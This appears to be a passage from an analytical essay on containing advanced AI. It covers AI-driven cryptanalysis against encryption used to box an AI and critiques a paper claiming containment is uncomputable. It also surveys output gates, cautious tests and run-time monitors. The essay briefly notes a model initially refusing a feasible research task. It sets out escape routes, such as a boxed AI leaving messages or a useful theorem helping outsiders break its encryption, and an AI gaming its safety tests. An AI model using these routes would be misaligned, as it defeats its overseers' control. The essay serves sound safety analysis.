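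AI has also helped refute an attack on HAWK. In June 2026 Cong Ling and three colleagues conjectured that their method could recover HAWK keys in polynomial time. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) describes spending two days implementing the method with help from two language models. It succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials at a very small size and in none of 51 at twice that size, and he traced the failure to one of its unproved assumptions. After Anthropic's announcement, Ling wrote that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis" and that it had outpaced his group both times.

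### Seven rounds of AES

Anthropic's second result concerns AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's safety margin. Mythos Preview sped up the best known attack on the seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800.

The attack is still impractical. It requires the encryptions of about 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker, and Green estimates the remaining work at 2^89 cipher operations. He considers the attack a small improvement on work from 2013. Nobody has run the full attack, so the speedup is a projection from tests of its parts. The model at first refused to try, on the grounds that nobody could improve on the existing attacks. It took about a week to develop the method, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident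 that it was correct.

AES matters less to a cryptographic box than lattices do, although an operator might use it to protect the wires between Terrisse's three sites. Green expects ciphers like AES to hold up better than public-key encryption, because their designers can make them as messy as they like. Public-key encryption needs a mathematical problem with a hidden shortcut for the key holder. People know only a handful of such problems, and too few people have studied them to be sure that no better attacks exist, a weakness that FHE shares.

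### What CryptanalysisBench measures

Researchers from Anthropic, ETH Zurich and other universities released a test of code-breaking ability, CryptanalysisBench, on 20 July. Its 191 tasks come mainly from four NIST competitions. Schneier (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, reproduces the results for five models:

- On schemes with known practical attacks, the models broke between 65% and 86%.
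- On schemes without a known practical attack, they broke between 6 and 12 at full strength. They also broke between 24 and 61 scaled-down variants.
- A third group contains schemes in real use, at the frontier of what cryptanalysts can attack.

The first score may partly reflect attacks in the models' training data. The second is more worrying because there was no known practical attack to recall. The models also found an error in the published security proof of an encryption scheme called KINDI. A box's operator also relies on such proofs, and a mistake in one could go unnoticed for years.

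A program can check a practical attack by testing whether it recovers the key. This makes the benchmark's results reliable, but it also means that we can learn little from its scores about theoretical attacks such as the one on AES. Green considers checking the main bottleneck for theoretical results.

### Has AI made progress on learning with errors?

The HAWK attack doesn't apply to FHE, which relies on a different lattice problem, learning with errors (LWE). But on 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four more lattice papers containing results found by an unreleased Claude model, and one of them comes closer to affecting FHE.

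It describes a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattice problems. According to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*, these include variants of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, two structured forms of LWE. Plain LWE uses a large table of independent random numbers. In Ring-LWE, the first row determines the rest. Each row shifts the one above by one place, and the number that drops off the end moves to the front with its sign changed. If the first row is 5, 2, 7, 1, the second is −1, 5, 2, 7. A table with 32,768 rows therefore needs 32,768 random numbers instead of about a billion.

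CKKS, the scheme behind most of the encrypted language models described earlier, uses Ring-LWE because its algebraic structure makes encryption much faster. Attackers can also try to exploit that structure.

The new algorithm is no practical threat to the NIST standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which also use structured lattices. A review group of 21 cryptographers estimated that even 2^1000 quantum operations would not be enough to break the smallest versions of these standards. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a member of the group and one of the designers of the whole-number FHE scheme, called the attack "very, very theoretical" in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption* reports that the work did not improve conventional-computer attacks on mainstream lattice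 schemes.

The theoretical concern is that, if the parameters grow in a certain way, the algorithm takes quasi-polynomial time, which grows far more slowly than exponential time. For example, doubling the problem size n from 1,024 to 2,048 makes an attack that takes 2^n steps 2^1024 times slower, but it makes an attack that takes n^(log₂ n) steps only about two million times slower. Larger keys therefore add much less security against a quasi-polynomial attack.

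The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the review group expects improvements soon but doesn't know whether they could ever threaten the actual standards. The group's estimate of the computation an attack needs doesn't apply directly to FHE, which uses much larger tables and relatively less noise. In The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls for other mathematical foundations for computing on encrypted data, "at least as a backup".

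Anthropic says the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones. A box's operator could switch to plain LWE, but would lose much of the efficiency that keeps the overhead as low as 12,000 times.

All this makes it harder to judge how secure LWE is. The case for its security has always been that skilled people have publicly tried to break it and failed. Some of the most capable attackers are now AI models inside companies. In Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*, Chris Peikert, another member of the group, asks AI companies to publish their failed attacks as well as their successful ones.

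### Could the boxed AI break its own encryption?

Christiano's Hal never sees the ciphertext and doesn't have the secret key, which counts against the simplest form of the objection, that Hal could break out from inside. When Hal's code combines two bits, the machine multiplies two large numbers, such as 17,024 and 23,027, but the code deals only with the bits.

Suppose the operator carelessly gives Hal the public key, and Hal works out the secret key from it. Hal still can't send the secret key to anyone, because everything it writes stays encrypted until the output gate approves it. Hal would also have to do the calculation under FHE, which is much slower. Kun estimates a million-fold slowdown for exact calculations, and at that rate even the attack on HAWK-256 would take more than 400 years on the same server.

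The danger therefore depends less on Hal's own skill at code-breaking than on whether an efficient attack exists and whether anyone outside can find and use it. Christiano's proof turns any way of detecting Hal into an attack on the encryption, so if an efficient attack exists, the proof no longer guarantees anything. Somebody still has to carry out the attack for Hal to get out, but that could be another AI. The HAWK result shows that such an AI may need only $100,000 and a supervisor who isn't an expert.

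An attacker who recovered the secret key could copy Hal and run it without encryption, or read the answers that the gate had rejected. Hal might leave messages for such a reader. Hal could also help an attacker through an approved answer. If the operator asks for new mathematics, a correct and useful theorem about lattices might be what someone outside needs to break the box.

Attackers can also copy the ciphertext now and wait for a better method. In Christiano's scheme the operator destroys Hal after the run, but any copies that other people have made survive. HAWK's designers could withdraw it before anyone depended on it, but nobody can withdraw a stolen ciphertext, so the encryption has to hold for as long as a copy exists.

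An operator could protect the box against another attack like the one on HAWK by choosing larger parameters from the start, but the box would run even more slowly. Larger parameters would help much less against a polynomial-time attack. The review group recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both. For an ordinary message, this can mean encrypting it twice. In a box, the second scheme would have to run all of the first scheme's encrypted computation, so the overheads would multiply. Two layers that each slow the AI down 12,000 times would together slow it down 144 million times.

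### If there is no problem to solve

None of these results weakens the secret sharing in Terrisse's three-party box, because one machine's data alone reveals nothing about the secret, even to a better mathematician. That is an advantage now that AI models have begun to find attacks that experts missed.

But the same models are also good at breaking into computers. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview could find and exploit vulnerabilities in almost every piece of software it tried, including several major cryptographic libraries. Those flaws were programmers' mistakes, not weaknesses in the mathematics. An attacker who used such flaws to take over two of Terrisse's three machines could read the whole program without solving any hard problem. In Christiano's scheme, breaking into the machine that runs the AI reveals only ciphertext, although the computer that holds the key still needs protection.

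Choosing between the two designs means guessing whether attackers will solve a lattice problem before they break into two computers. Evidence from 2026 suggests the computers are the easier target. Mythos Preview had already broken into real software when it found the HAWK attack, while LWE at practical sizes was still unbroken in December.

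## The 2021 argument that containment is uncomputable

If containment is impossible in principle, as Alfonseca and colleagues argue, stronger encryption would be of little use. They posted a first version of *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* in 2016 and published the final one in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in January 2021. According to the abstract, fundamental limits of computing itself make total containment of a superintelligence impossible. The argument doesn't involve cryptography but rests on the halting problem, the fact that no single algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it will eventually stop.

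### What "containable" means in the paper

Alfonseca and colleagues begin with the control methods in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Some of these limit what an AI can do, for example by boxing it or by setting tripwires that shut it down. Others try to give it goals that serve people. The paper then supposes that people have contained an AI perfectly, so that experts can test it and decide whether to let it out. Could they be certain that it is harmless? That is a different question from whether the box will hold, and the formal part of the paper is about certainty of this kind. It uses two definitions:

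- A superintelligent machine is a programmable machine with a program R. It receives an input D, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to its output, R(D). R must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, which means that it can run any other program.
- Such a machine is containable if some control strategy prevents it from acting on the world when there is reason to predict that R(D) will harm humans, and allows it to act otherwise.

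The first definition doesn't require intelligence. Apart from its limited memory, an ordinary computer with an internet connection satisfies it, because it can run any program and its output can affect the world. Any result that follows from this definition alone therefore applies to such a computer as well as to a superintelligence.

The second definition is stricter than the usual meaning of containment. An AI in a box that lets nothing out is contained in the usual sense but not in the paper's, which also requires the control strategy to let the AI act whenever it would do no harm.

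Alfonseca and colleagues turn the second definition into two functions. Harm(R, D) returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans, and FALSE otherwise. Control(R, D) computes Harm(R, D), then disables the program if the result is TRUE and lets it run if FALSE. These functions are stricter than the definition in words because Harm must never be wrong, whereas someone can have good reason to predict that a program is harmless and still be mistaken.

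### From halting to harm

The proof needs one more program, HaltHarm. It takes a Turing machine T and an input I, and does two things:

1. Run T on I.
2. Run HarmHumans, a program that harms people and takes a finite time to do it.

HaltHarm reaches the second step only if T stops, so it harms people exactly when T stops on I. If a perfect Harm function existed, it could be used to find out whether any machine T stops on any input I, by checking whether HaltHarm would do harm when given T and I. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no perfect Harm function exists. This is the paper's Theorem 1, that the harming problem is undecidable. A perfect Control function can't exist either, because anyone could find out whether a program would do harm by watching whether Control disables it.

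A concrete case makes it easier to see what the theorem requires. Take a program with these instructions:

1. Set n to 4.
2. Look for two prime numbers that add up to n.
3. If there are two, add 2 to n and go back to step 2.
4. If there are none, run HarmHumans.

Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The program checks the even numbers in turn, finding that 4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3, 8 = 3 + 5. If the conjecture is true, the program searches forever and is harmless, but if it is false, the program eventually reaches an exception and does harm. A perfect Harm function would therefore settle the conjecture. It was still a famous open problem when Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) discussed it in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*. They cite a Turing machine with only 25 states that carries out the search,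 so the program can be small.

But we can know what the program will do this year without settling the conjecture. According to Superinteressante's *O que são os teoremas da incompletude de Gödel?*, people have checked every even number up to 4 × 10^18. A computer testing a billion even numbers a second would take about 63 years to get that far.

The contradiction arises only if a single test must be right about HaltHarm for every T and every I. The Goldbach program alone does not prove the theorem, because for any one program, some test gives the right answer.

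The proof also depends on step 1 of HaltHarm, which runs T, being harmless. If running T could hurt somebody, HaltHarm might do harm even when T never stopped, so knowing whether HaltHarm is harmful would no longer tell us whether T stops. Alfonseca and colleagues rule this out on the grounds that a Turing machine is isolated from the external world. They therefore assume that a program with no way to affect the world can't hurt anyone. Harm is trivial to compute for such programs because the answer is always FALSE. Christiano and Terrisse are trying to achieve this kind of isolation on real machines. They may fail for physical reasons, but Theorem 1 gives no reason to expect them to fail.

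### From all programs to one superintelligence

Theorem 1 is about arbitrary programs, so the paper adds Assumption 2 to apply it to a superintelligence. Because R and the state of the world are arbitrarily complex, R must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, and D must include every input such a machine can run. R's language must also contain at least one explicit operation, HarmHumans, that harms people in finite time. From this the paper derives Corollary 3, that the containment problem is incomputable.

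Part of this step is sound. HaltHarm is one fixed program, and only its input changes. Harm could therefore be undecidable for a single AI over all the situations it might face, without requiring infinitely many different AIs.

But that AI would have to behave like HaltHarm. For every T and I, there would have to be some state of the world in which it ran T on I and did harm if and only if T halted. Assumption 2 gives R the ability to do this but doesn't imply that R ever does. For a superintelligence that can simulate any Turing machine but never uses HarmHumans, whatever its input, a test that always answers FALSE is correct in every situation. Finding out whether a real AI is like this may be extremely hard, but the corollary doesn't show that it is impossible.

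Assumption 2 also gives the AI access to a harmful operation. This is reasonable for an AI that people want to use, because even a written answer might persuade someone to do something terrible, but not for an AI running under encryption whose output nobody has decrypted. If Christiano's proof is right, such an AI has no operation that counts as HarmHumans until the operator decrypts something.

### Does a harm test have to simulate the program?

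Alfonseca and colleagues write that testing for harm must itself be harmless, and conclude that any test must simulate R(D) in isolation and predict the consequences. They repeat in the abstract that strict containment requires simulation. This is an assumption that doesn't follow from the premise, because a test can also be harmless without running the program, for instance by only reading its text.

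Suppose a program starts at 0, adds 2 at every step and runs HarmHumans if it ever reaches 7. Simulating it produces 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on, but the simulation alone never establishes that the program is harmless. Anyone who reads the instructions can see that it produces only even numbers and so never reaches 7.

A much harder example comes from the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the prime numbers. Blanchard and colleagues mention a 744-state Turing machine that stops only if the hypothesis is false. If it is true, a simulation of the machine would run forever without proving anything. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. According to Hindustan Times' *AI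 has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, two independent groups confirmed it the next day. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that they used several proof-checking programs, so the proof could be wrong only if all of them had undetected bugs. The proof therefore establishes, without a general test for halting, that the 744-state machine runs forever and that HaltHarm would be harmless if T were that machine.

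Theorem 1 does not depend on the claim about simulation, because its proof covers any algorithm, however it works. But the claim matters to the argument's popular appeal. It suggests that containing a superintelligence would require reproducing its thinking, which the theorem does not support.

### Allowing every harmless run

Theorem 1 also depends on requiring Control both to block every harmful run and to allow every harmless one. It rules out a single procedure that always does both, but either is easy alone. An operator can block every harmful run by never switching the AI on, or allow every harmless run by never interfering.

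In the Goldbach example, a cautious operator could read step 4, see an instruction to harm people, and refuse to run the program. If the conjecture is true, the operator has blocked a harmless program, which counts as a failure of containment in the paper's sense, though few people would call it one.

An operator who refuses harmless runs loses some of the AI's usefulness, and Alfonseca and colleagues are right that total isolation would mean giving up its benefits. But how much a cautious operator must give up depends on which programs they want to run, and undecidability alone doesn't determine the amount. The theorem would still hold if some test blocked every harmful program and wrongly blocked only a few strange harmless ones.

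### Would anyone notice a superintelligence?

The paper also claims that people may not know when superintelligent machines have arrived. It bases this on Rice's theorem, which it states as "any non-trivial property of a Turing machine is undecidable". A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. The paper's examples are "harm humans" and "display superintelligence".

This wording is too broad. Rice's theorem is about properties of what a program computes, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. It does not cover how the program is written or how long it takes. The difference is clear from a few examples:

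| Question about a Turing machine | Is it only about what the machine computes? | Can one algorithm answer it for every machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Does it accept any input at all? | Yes | No |
| Does it accept exactly one input, like a password checker? | Yes | No |
| Does it have more than 100 states? | No | Yes, by counting them |
| Does it run for more than 1,000 steps on a blank tape? | No | Yes, by running it for 1,001 steps |

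The proof depends on this restriction and uses the same construction as HaltHarm. Suppose some program Q has a given property of what programs compute, and a program that loops forever on every input lacks it. For any T and I, we can write a new program that first runs T on I and then does whatever Q does. If T stops, the new program computes the same thing as Q and has the property. If T never stops, the new program computes nothing and lacks it. A perfect test for the property would therefore solve the halting problem. (If the looping program has the property, the proof works the same way with a Q that lacks it.) The argument fails for a property like "has more than 100 states", because the new program can compute the same thing as Q with a different number of states.

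Whether a program harms humans depends on more than what it computes. The output "open valve 3" may water a garden or flood a mine, depending on what the valve is connected to. Speed also matters, since an autopilot that computes a correction in a millisecond is safer than one that takes a minute to compute the same correction. If someone fixes a list of harmful outputs in advance, whether a program ever produces one of them is a question about what it computes, so Rice's theorem applies. Theorem 1 avoids this problem in a similar way, by stipulating that HarmHumans always does harm.

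"Displays superintelligence" has the same problem with speed. A program that needed a billion years for each brilliant answer would compute the same thing as a fast one, but nobody would worry about it in the same way. Even if the property were undecidable in general, people might still be able to recognise a particular superintelligence. Rice's theorem also rules out a perfect general test for whether programs play chess well on boards of any size, but a person can find out whether a particular program plays well by playing against it. Babcock and colleagues gave a better reason for doubt, unrelated to computability, which is that a capable AI might interfere with the tests.

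### Busy beavers

To show how hard containment would be in practice, Alfonseca and colleagues compare it with a puzzle that the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. The puzzle concerns all Turing machines with n states and two symbols, 0 and 1, each started on a tape full of 0s. Some run forever. Among those that stop, the busy beaver is the one that leaves the most 1s on the tape. Alfonseca and colleagues ask the reader to imagine preventing programs from being busy beavers instead of from doing harm.

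No single algorithm can find the busy beaver for every n. This is easiest to see with a related number, S(n), the largest number of steps that any n-state machine takes before stopping when it starts on a blank tape. If an algorithm could compute S(n) for every n, we could decide whether any such machine halts by running it for S(n) steps, because a machine still running after that would never stop.

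Alfonseca and colleagues wrote that busy beavers were known only for machines with fewer than five states, and that about 40 five-state machines remained undecided. They thought it reasonable to assume that inspecting a superintelligence, which has far more states, would be harder still. The five-state case has since been solved. In the spring of 2024 an online group called the bbchallenge Collaboration, most of whose contributors have no academic affiliation, released a proof that the computer program Coq had checked. Blanchard and colleagues give these values:

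| Number of states n | Most steps before stopping, S(n) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 21 |
| 4 | 107 |
| 5 | 47,176,870 |

The five-state machine that runs longest before halting was already known in 1989. The hard part was proving that every five-state machine still running after that many steps would run forever. Allen Brady, who had proved the four-state value, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the five-state value.

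There are 16.7 trillion five-state machines. The collaboration reduced them to 181,385,789 by leaving out duplicates and variants that differ only in instructions the machine never reaches. It then ran these through a series of programs called deciders, each of which can settle a large family of cases. Most deciders work like the argument about even numbers. They look for a set of situations that includes the machine's starting point, contains no situation in which the machine stops, and has no way out. If a decider finds such a set, the machine can never stop.

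No decider could settle thirteen of the machines, so people had to write a separate proof for each. One of them, Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps before it settles into an endless loop. Simulating it to that point would take about 10^35 years at a billion steps a second. The Coq proof for another machine is almost 7,000 lines long.

As Blanchard and colleagues point out, there is still no universal decider, but people now have a correct answer about every machine in this group, including those that Alfonseca and colleagues cited as unsolved. There is even a perfect harm test for some of HaltHarm's inputs. When T is a five-state machine that starts on a tape of 0s, HaltHarm does harm if and only if T halts within 47,176,870 steps, which a modern computer can run in about a second.

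Six-state machines are much harder to settle. The bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)* counted 608 undecided machines on 30 October 2026, treating equivalent machines as one. One of them is Antihydra, and whether it stops depends on a simple sequence of numbers that starts at 8. If the current number x is even, the next is 3x/2, and if x is odd, the next is (3x − 1)/2, so the sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60. Antihydra stops only if, at some point, the sequence has included more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. A rough probability calculation puts the chance of this at about 1 in 10^224,394,395, but nobody has proved that it won't happen, and the problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, which has remained unproven for decades.

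Most mathematicians work within a set of axioms called ZF (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory). Blanchard and colleagues mention a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF and stops if it finds one. By a theorem of Kurt Gödel, ZF can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but no proof within ZF can show that it does. A harm test that accepted only proofs in ZF would never approve a HaltHarm built on this machine, even though hardly any mathematician expects the machine to stop.

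The busy beaver results therefore support part of what Alfonseca and colleagues say, since nobody can currently predict what some very small programs will do. But their comparison infers the difficulty of the problem too readily from the number of states. To find S(n), one has to settle even the hardest n-state machine. A larger n makes that worst case harder, but it doesn't make every large machine hard to understand. A program with a million instructions and no loops always stops, while Antihydra has six states and nobody can prove what it will do. Developers can also choose what to build rather than accept an arbitrary program of a given size, although the AI systems they train today are not designed to be easy to prove things about.

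### What the authors concede

The 2021 version adds two concessions to the 2016 version. After Corollary 3, Alfonseca and colleagues note that people make progress on other incomputable problems, such as checking source code, by accepting approximate solutions. They write that a harm test would, at best, have an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". In the passage on busy beavers, they add that an incomputable problem may still be solvable for any given n, but the complexity of the algorithm that solves it must grow without limit as n increases.

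The value of an arbitrarily small error rate depends on which programs the test examines. A guess based on probability is almost certainly right about a program like Antihydra, which nobody designed to mislead anyone. But a superintelligence might deliberately write programs that the test gets wrong, as Christiano feared with his friendliness test. A test that errs on one in a billion randomly chosen programs could then err on every program the AI submits. The theorem implies that any test must sometimes err or fail to answer, but not that it must make the dangerous error of approving a harmful program.

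Both versions also concede that people trust ordinary software without proof. Nobody can prove in general that opening an app on a phone won't set off a chain of events that launches nuclear missiles, yet billions of people use phones and this hasn't happened. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people are confident "for all practical purposes" that their programs are not among the troublesome cases. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, especially one that adapts by learning, but say that computability theory cannot settle the question. Because the theorem applies equally to phones and to superintelligence, it gives no reason to treat a superintelligence as more dangerous.

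They are more dismissive of formal verification, the practice of proving mathematically that a program behaves as specified. They write that it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling, and that the problems people would want a superintelligence to solve don't fit within those restrictions. This engineering judgement may be true, but it does not follow from Theorem 1.

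### The press release and the headlines

The concessions had little effect on how the public heard about the paper. The Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, said that controlling a superintelligent AI would be "fundamentally impossible". Further down, it says more accurately that "no single algorithm" can determine whether an AI would harm the world. It also mentions walling the AI off from the internet and all other devices. The drawback it gives is that the AI would be less powerful, not that the wall would fail.

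In the press release, Iyad Rahwan, one of the paper's authors, explains the result by saying that a containment algorithm might halt its own operations. People would then not know whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the AI, which he says would make the algorithm unusable. But Control, as the paper defines it, runs the AI only after Harm returns FALSE. If Harm never returns an answer, the AI stays off, so the operator loses time and electricity but nobody is harmed.

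Other outlets mostly repeated the stronger claim. *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, from IMDEA Networks, where another author works, reported that control "would not be possible". The trade site ProcessOnline left even the reference to theory out of its headline, *Super-intelligent AI would be uncontrollable* (2021). Lifeboat Foundation's *Superintelligent AI May Be Impossible to Control; That’s the Good News* (2021), reposted from the magazine IEEE Spectrum, was more careful about control but added that the study "quashes any hope" of detecting such an AI before someone creates it, a claim Rice's theorem doesn't support.

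In an article, the popular science site ScienceAlert asked whether people could control a superintelligence and answered "almost definitely not". Its main reason was that control requires a simulation and people can't simulate what they don't understand. This argument relies on the paper's unproved assumption rather than its theorem. A later version of the article correctly explained that people can tell whether some specific programs halt, but still concluded that a superintelligence is "not containable".

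The press attention prompted researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) to publish *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* in February 2021. By then the lead author, Manuel Alfonseca, had described the result more modestly. Synced's *Will Humans Be Able to Control Superintelligent AI?* (2021), whose headline gave the answer as "No", quoted an email in which he wrote that a superintelligence "can be controlled in some cases, but not all". He thought that even human-level AI might be a century or more away, or might never arrive, in which case the theorem would remain a theoretical exercise.

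## Replies to the argument: checkable programs, cautious tests and run-time monitors

In its February 2021 response, CSER accepts the mathematics but disputes what follows from it. The theorem rules out a procedure that can predict the consequences of every program. Engineers have little use for such a procedure, because they study particular programs and can write them to be easier to study. CSER points out that anyone can predict what a program will do if it prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops, and that researchers have also proved things about much larger software, such as an operating system. Similarly, mathematicians can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

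### Can a useful AI avoid running arbitrary programs?

Alfonseca and colleagues tried to block this reply by assuming that a superintelligence can run any program as part of its own. CSER answers that engineers could build an AI that doesn't do this. The problems people want to solve are not arbitrary, so even an AI that beats people at every routine task would need only programs that help with those problems. A person with paper, a pencil and a rubber could also carry out any program by hand, but nobody calls people unpredictable in principle for that reason, because people choose what to work out.

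The comparison with people is less reassuring than it sounds. CSER says people are hard to predict in practice because nobody designed them to be predictable, but the same is true of large neural networks, which developers train instead of writing out their rules. CSER concedes that complex programs can have unintended consequences and calls this a great potential source of risk. It also says that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. That seems too optimistic given Antihydra, a six-state machine that nobody designed to be difficult and whose behaviour nobody can prove, though programs that people write for a purpose are rarely like it.

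A more serious objection is that useful AI systems write and run code. In 2021 this could be seen as a design choice that developers might avoid. AI agents in 2026 do it routinely, and much of their value depends on it. An agent with command-line access can run any program, within limits on time and memory.

An obedient agent can behave like HaltHarm. Suppose a user asks it to run a program T and, if T ever finishes, to delete a colleague's files. The agent will do harm if and only if T finishes, so no test can correctly predict the outcome of every such request. The earlier objection to Corollary 3, that a superintelligence might have dangerous abilities and never use them, is much weaker for an agent that carries out any instruction.

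However, the operator can restrict what the agent's commands do. If the sandbox cuts off every command after ten minutes, running T for ten minutes shows whether it finishes in time. If the agent has no permission to delete the files, nobody needs to know whether T finishes. CSER's advice to keep an AI from executing arbitrary subroutines can still help with agents that write code, but the restrictions have to be in the environment that runs the code.

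Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, would build the restrictions into the AI itself. They propose starting from a finite set of components with proven alignment and combining them only through operations that preserve it. This gives an infinite family of aligned AIs without requiring a general test to recognise them. The method works well for a property such as stopping, because a chain of components that each stop will also stop. Harmlessness is harder to preserve, because reading a confidential file and sending a message may each be harmless, but a program that does one after the other can leak the file.

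### Tests that may refuse a safe program

Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006), in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, studied which rules a computer can enforce on untrusted programs. One method is to examine each program before it runs and accept or reject it within a finite time. No test of this kind can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. But a test can accept only the programs that stop within 100 steps, whatever their input. A program can read at most 100 symbols of input in that time, so the test can try every possible sequence of 100 symbols. With two symbols there are 2^100 sequences, about 10^30, so the test is possible in principle but impractical. Every program that passes will stop, but the test also rejects a program that stops after 101 steps.

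A cautious test for harm would work the same way, never accepting a harmful program but rejecting some harmless ones. The theorem implies that such a test must reject infinitely many harmless programs. If it wrongly rejected only finitely many, adding them to a list of exceptions would make the test perfect, which is impossible. Adding even one wrongly rejected program to the list improves the test, so no cautious test is the best possible.

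Even if a test rejects infinitely many programs, the operator may lose very little. Inserting instructions that do nothing turns one program into infinitely many variants, and the operator may not want any of them.

The operator can also set a deadline, so that nobody has to wait indefinitely, and reject any program the test hasn't accepted by then. This may reject some safe programs that the test would have accepted with more time, but it doesn't let through any more unsafe ones.

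Cautious tests have an advantage against a superintelligence that searches for a test's mistakes. If a test provably never accepts a harmful program, the superintelligence has no wrong acceptances to find, although the proof covers only the kinds of harm included in its definition.

Programmers already use tests like this for narrower purposes. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it obeys a certain rule, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. A typical rule is that the program must not touch memory outside its own area. At first people had to write the proofs by hand, but a compiler can now produce them automatically for some rules. Christiano wanted his output gate to require a proof of friendliness in the same way, but friendliness is much harder to define than a memory address.

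### Limiting the running time

If an AI has to stop within a million steps, someone can find out what it does on a given input by running it in isolation for a million steps. The question is then decidable, but the check takes as much computation as the run.

No checker can avoid this cost for every program, and a small change to Strachey's argument shows why. Suppose that a checker could always determine, in far fewer than a million steps, whether a program stops within a million. Write a program that does the following:

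1. Run the checker on this program itself.
2. If the answer is "stops in time", go round in a loop forever.
3. If the answer is "doesn't stop in time", stop at once.

If the checker is fast, a program can run it on itself, get the answer with plenty of steps left, and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted. So for some programs, a correct checker must work for about as long as the program is allowed to run. Many ordinary programs are much easier to check.

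Melo and colleagues observe that common neural networks have a limit on their running time. Each layer does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so a network with a finite number of layers always finishes. They assume the developers have a judge function, a program that takes an input and the network's output and returns true if the output is acceptable. If the input has L bits, the developers can run the network on all 2^L inputs and apply the judge to each result. This decides whether the network is aligned, as the judge defines it, but it would take far too long in practice. Ten characters of ordinary text take 80 bits, and running a network on all 2^80 inputs at a billion runs a second would take about 38 million years.

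Melo and colleagues therefore recommend judging each output as the network produces it. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a harmless standard answer. This arrangement is an output gate. The combined system always satisfies the judge and runs it only once per output. They say the main difficulty is defining the judge.

Their paper proves less than its title suggests. It restates Rice's theorem for AI and shows that the question becomes decidable for a network that always halts and has inputs of fixed size. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, an earlier version of the paper, write that if we can decide whether a system halts, we can decide its other properties too. That is wrong without the limit on input size. Consider a program that reads a number n, runs another program T for n steps, and does harm if and only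 if T has halted by then. It halts on every input, but it is harmful for some n exactly when T eventually halts, so deciding whether such programs are ever harmful would solve the halting problem.

The earlier version also explains why a language model that always stops may become an agent that doesn't. Developers limit the number of words a model can write in one reply, but an agent calls the model repeatedly in a loop that may never end. Melo and colleagues suggest a global step counter, or a built-in parameter that eventually forces the system into a final state it can't leave. They want few enough final states, about 32, for human specialists to examine each one. They say that halting only makes alignment decidable and doesn't make an AI aligned. Halting also doesn't end the AI's effects, since an agent could send an email or start another program on somebody else's computer before its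 counter runs out.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that finite systems are decidable only one at a time. His argument uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. If a statement about finite structures, such as possible configurations of a computer, is false for some structure, a search through larger and larger structures will eventually find the exception. If the statement is true for all of them, the search never ends, and Trakhtenbrot showed that no other method can confirm every true statement of this kind.

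The theorem is correct, but an operator who runs an AI on a particular computer needs a guarantee only for that computer. Gumbau Mezquita replies that an AI that modifies itself may produce a new configuration that the guarantee doesn't cover. That is a good reason to check the system again after every change, or to prevent changes, but it doesn't show that the original check was worthless.

### Watching instead of predicting

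A run-time monitor is a program that watches another program as it runs and stops it before a forbidden action. Schneider gives the example of a rule that a program must not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file yet:

| What the program has done so far | Its next step | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|
| It has not read a file | Send a message | Allows it |
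| It has not read a file | Read a file | Allows it and remembers |
| It has read a file | Read another file | Allows it |
| It has read a file | Send a message | Stops the program |

No algorithm can determine for every program whether it would ever break this rule, but the monitor doesn't need to know in advance to enforce it. Hamlen and colleagues explain that monitors enforce undecidable rules by waiting until a forbidden event is about to happen. They only have to look one step ahead. For instance, a monitor can protect the part of a disk that a computer needs to start up by checking, before each step, whether that step would write there.

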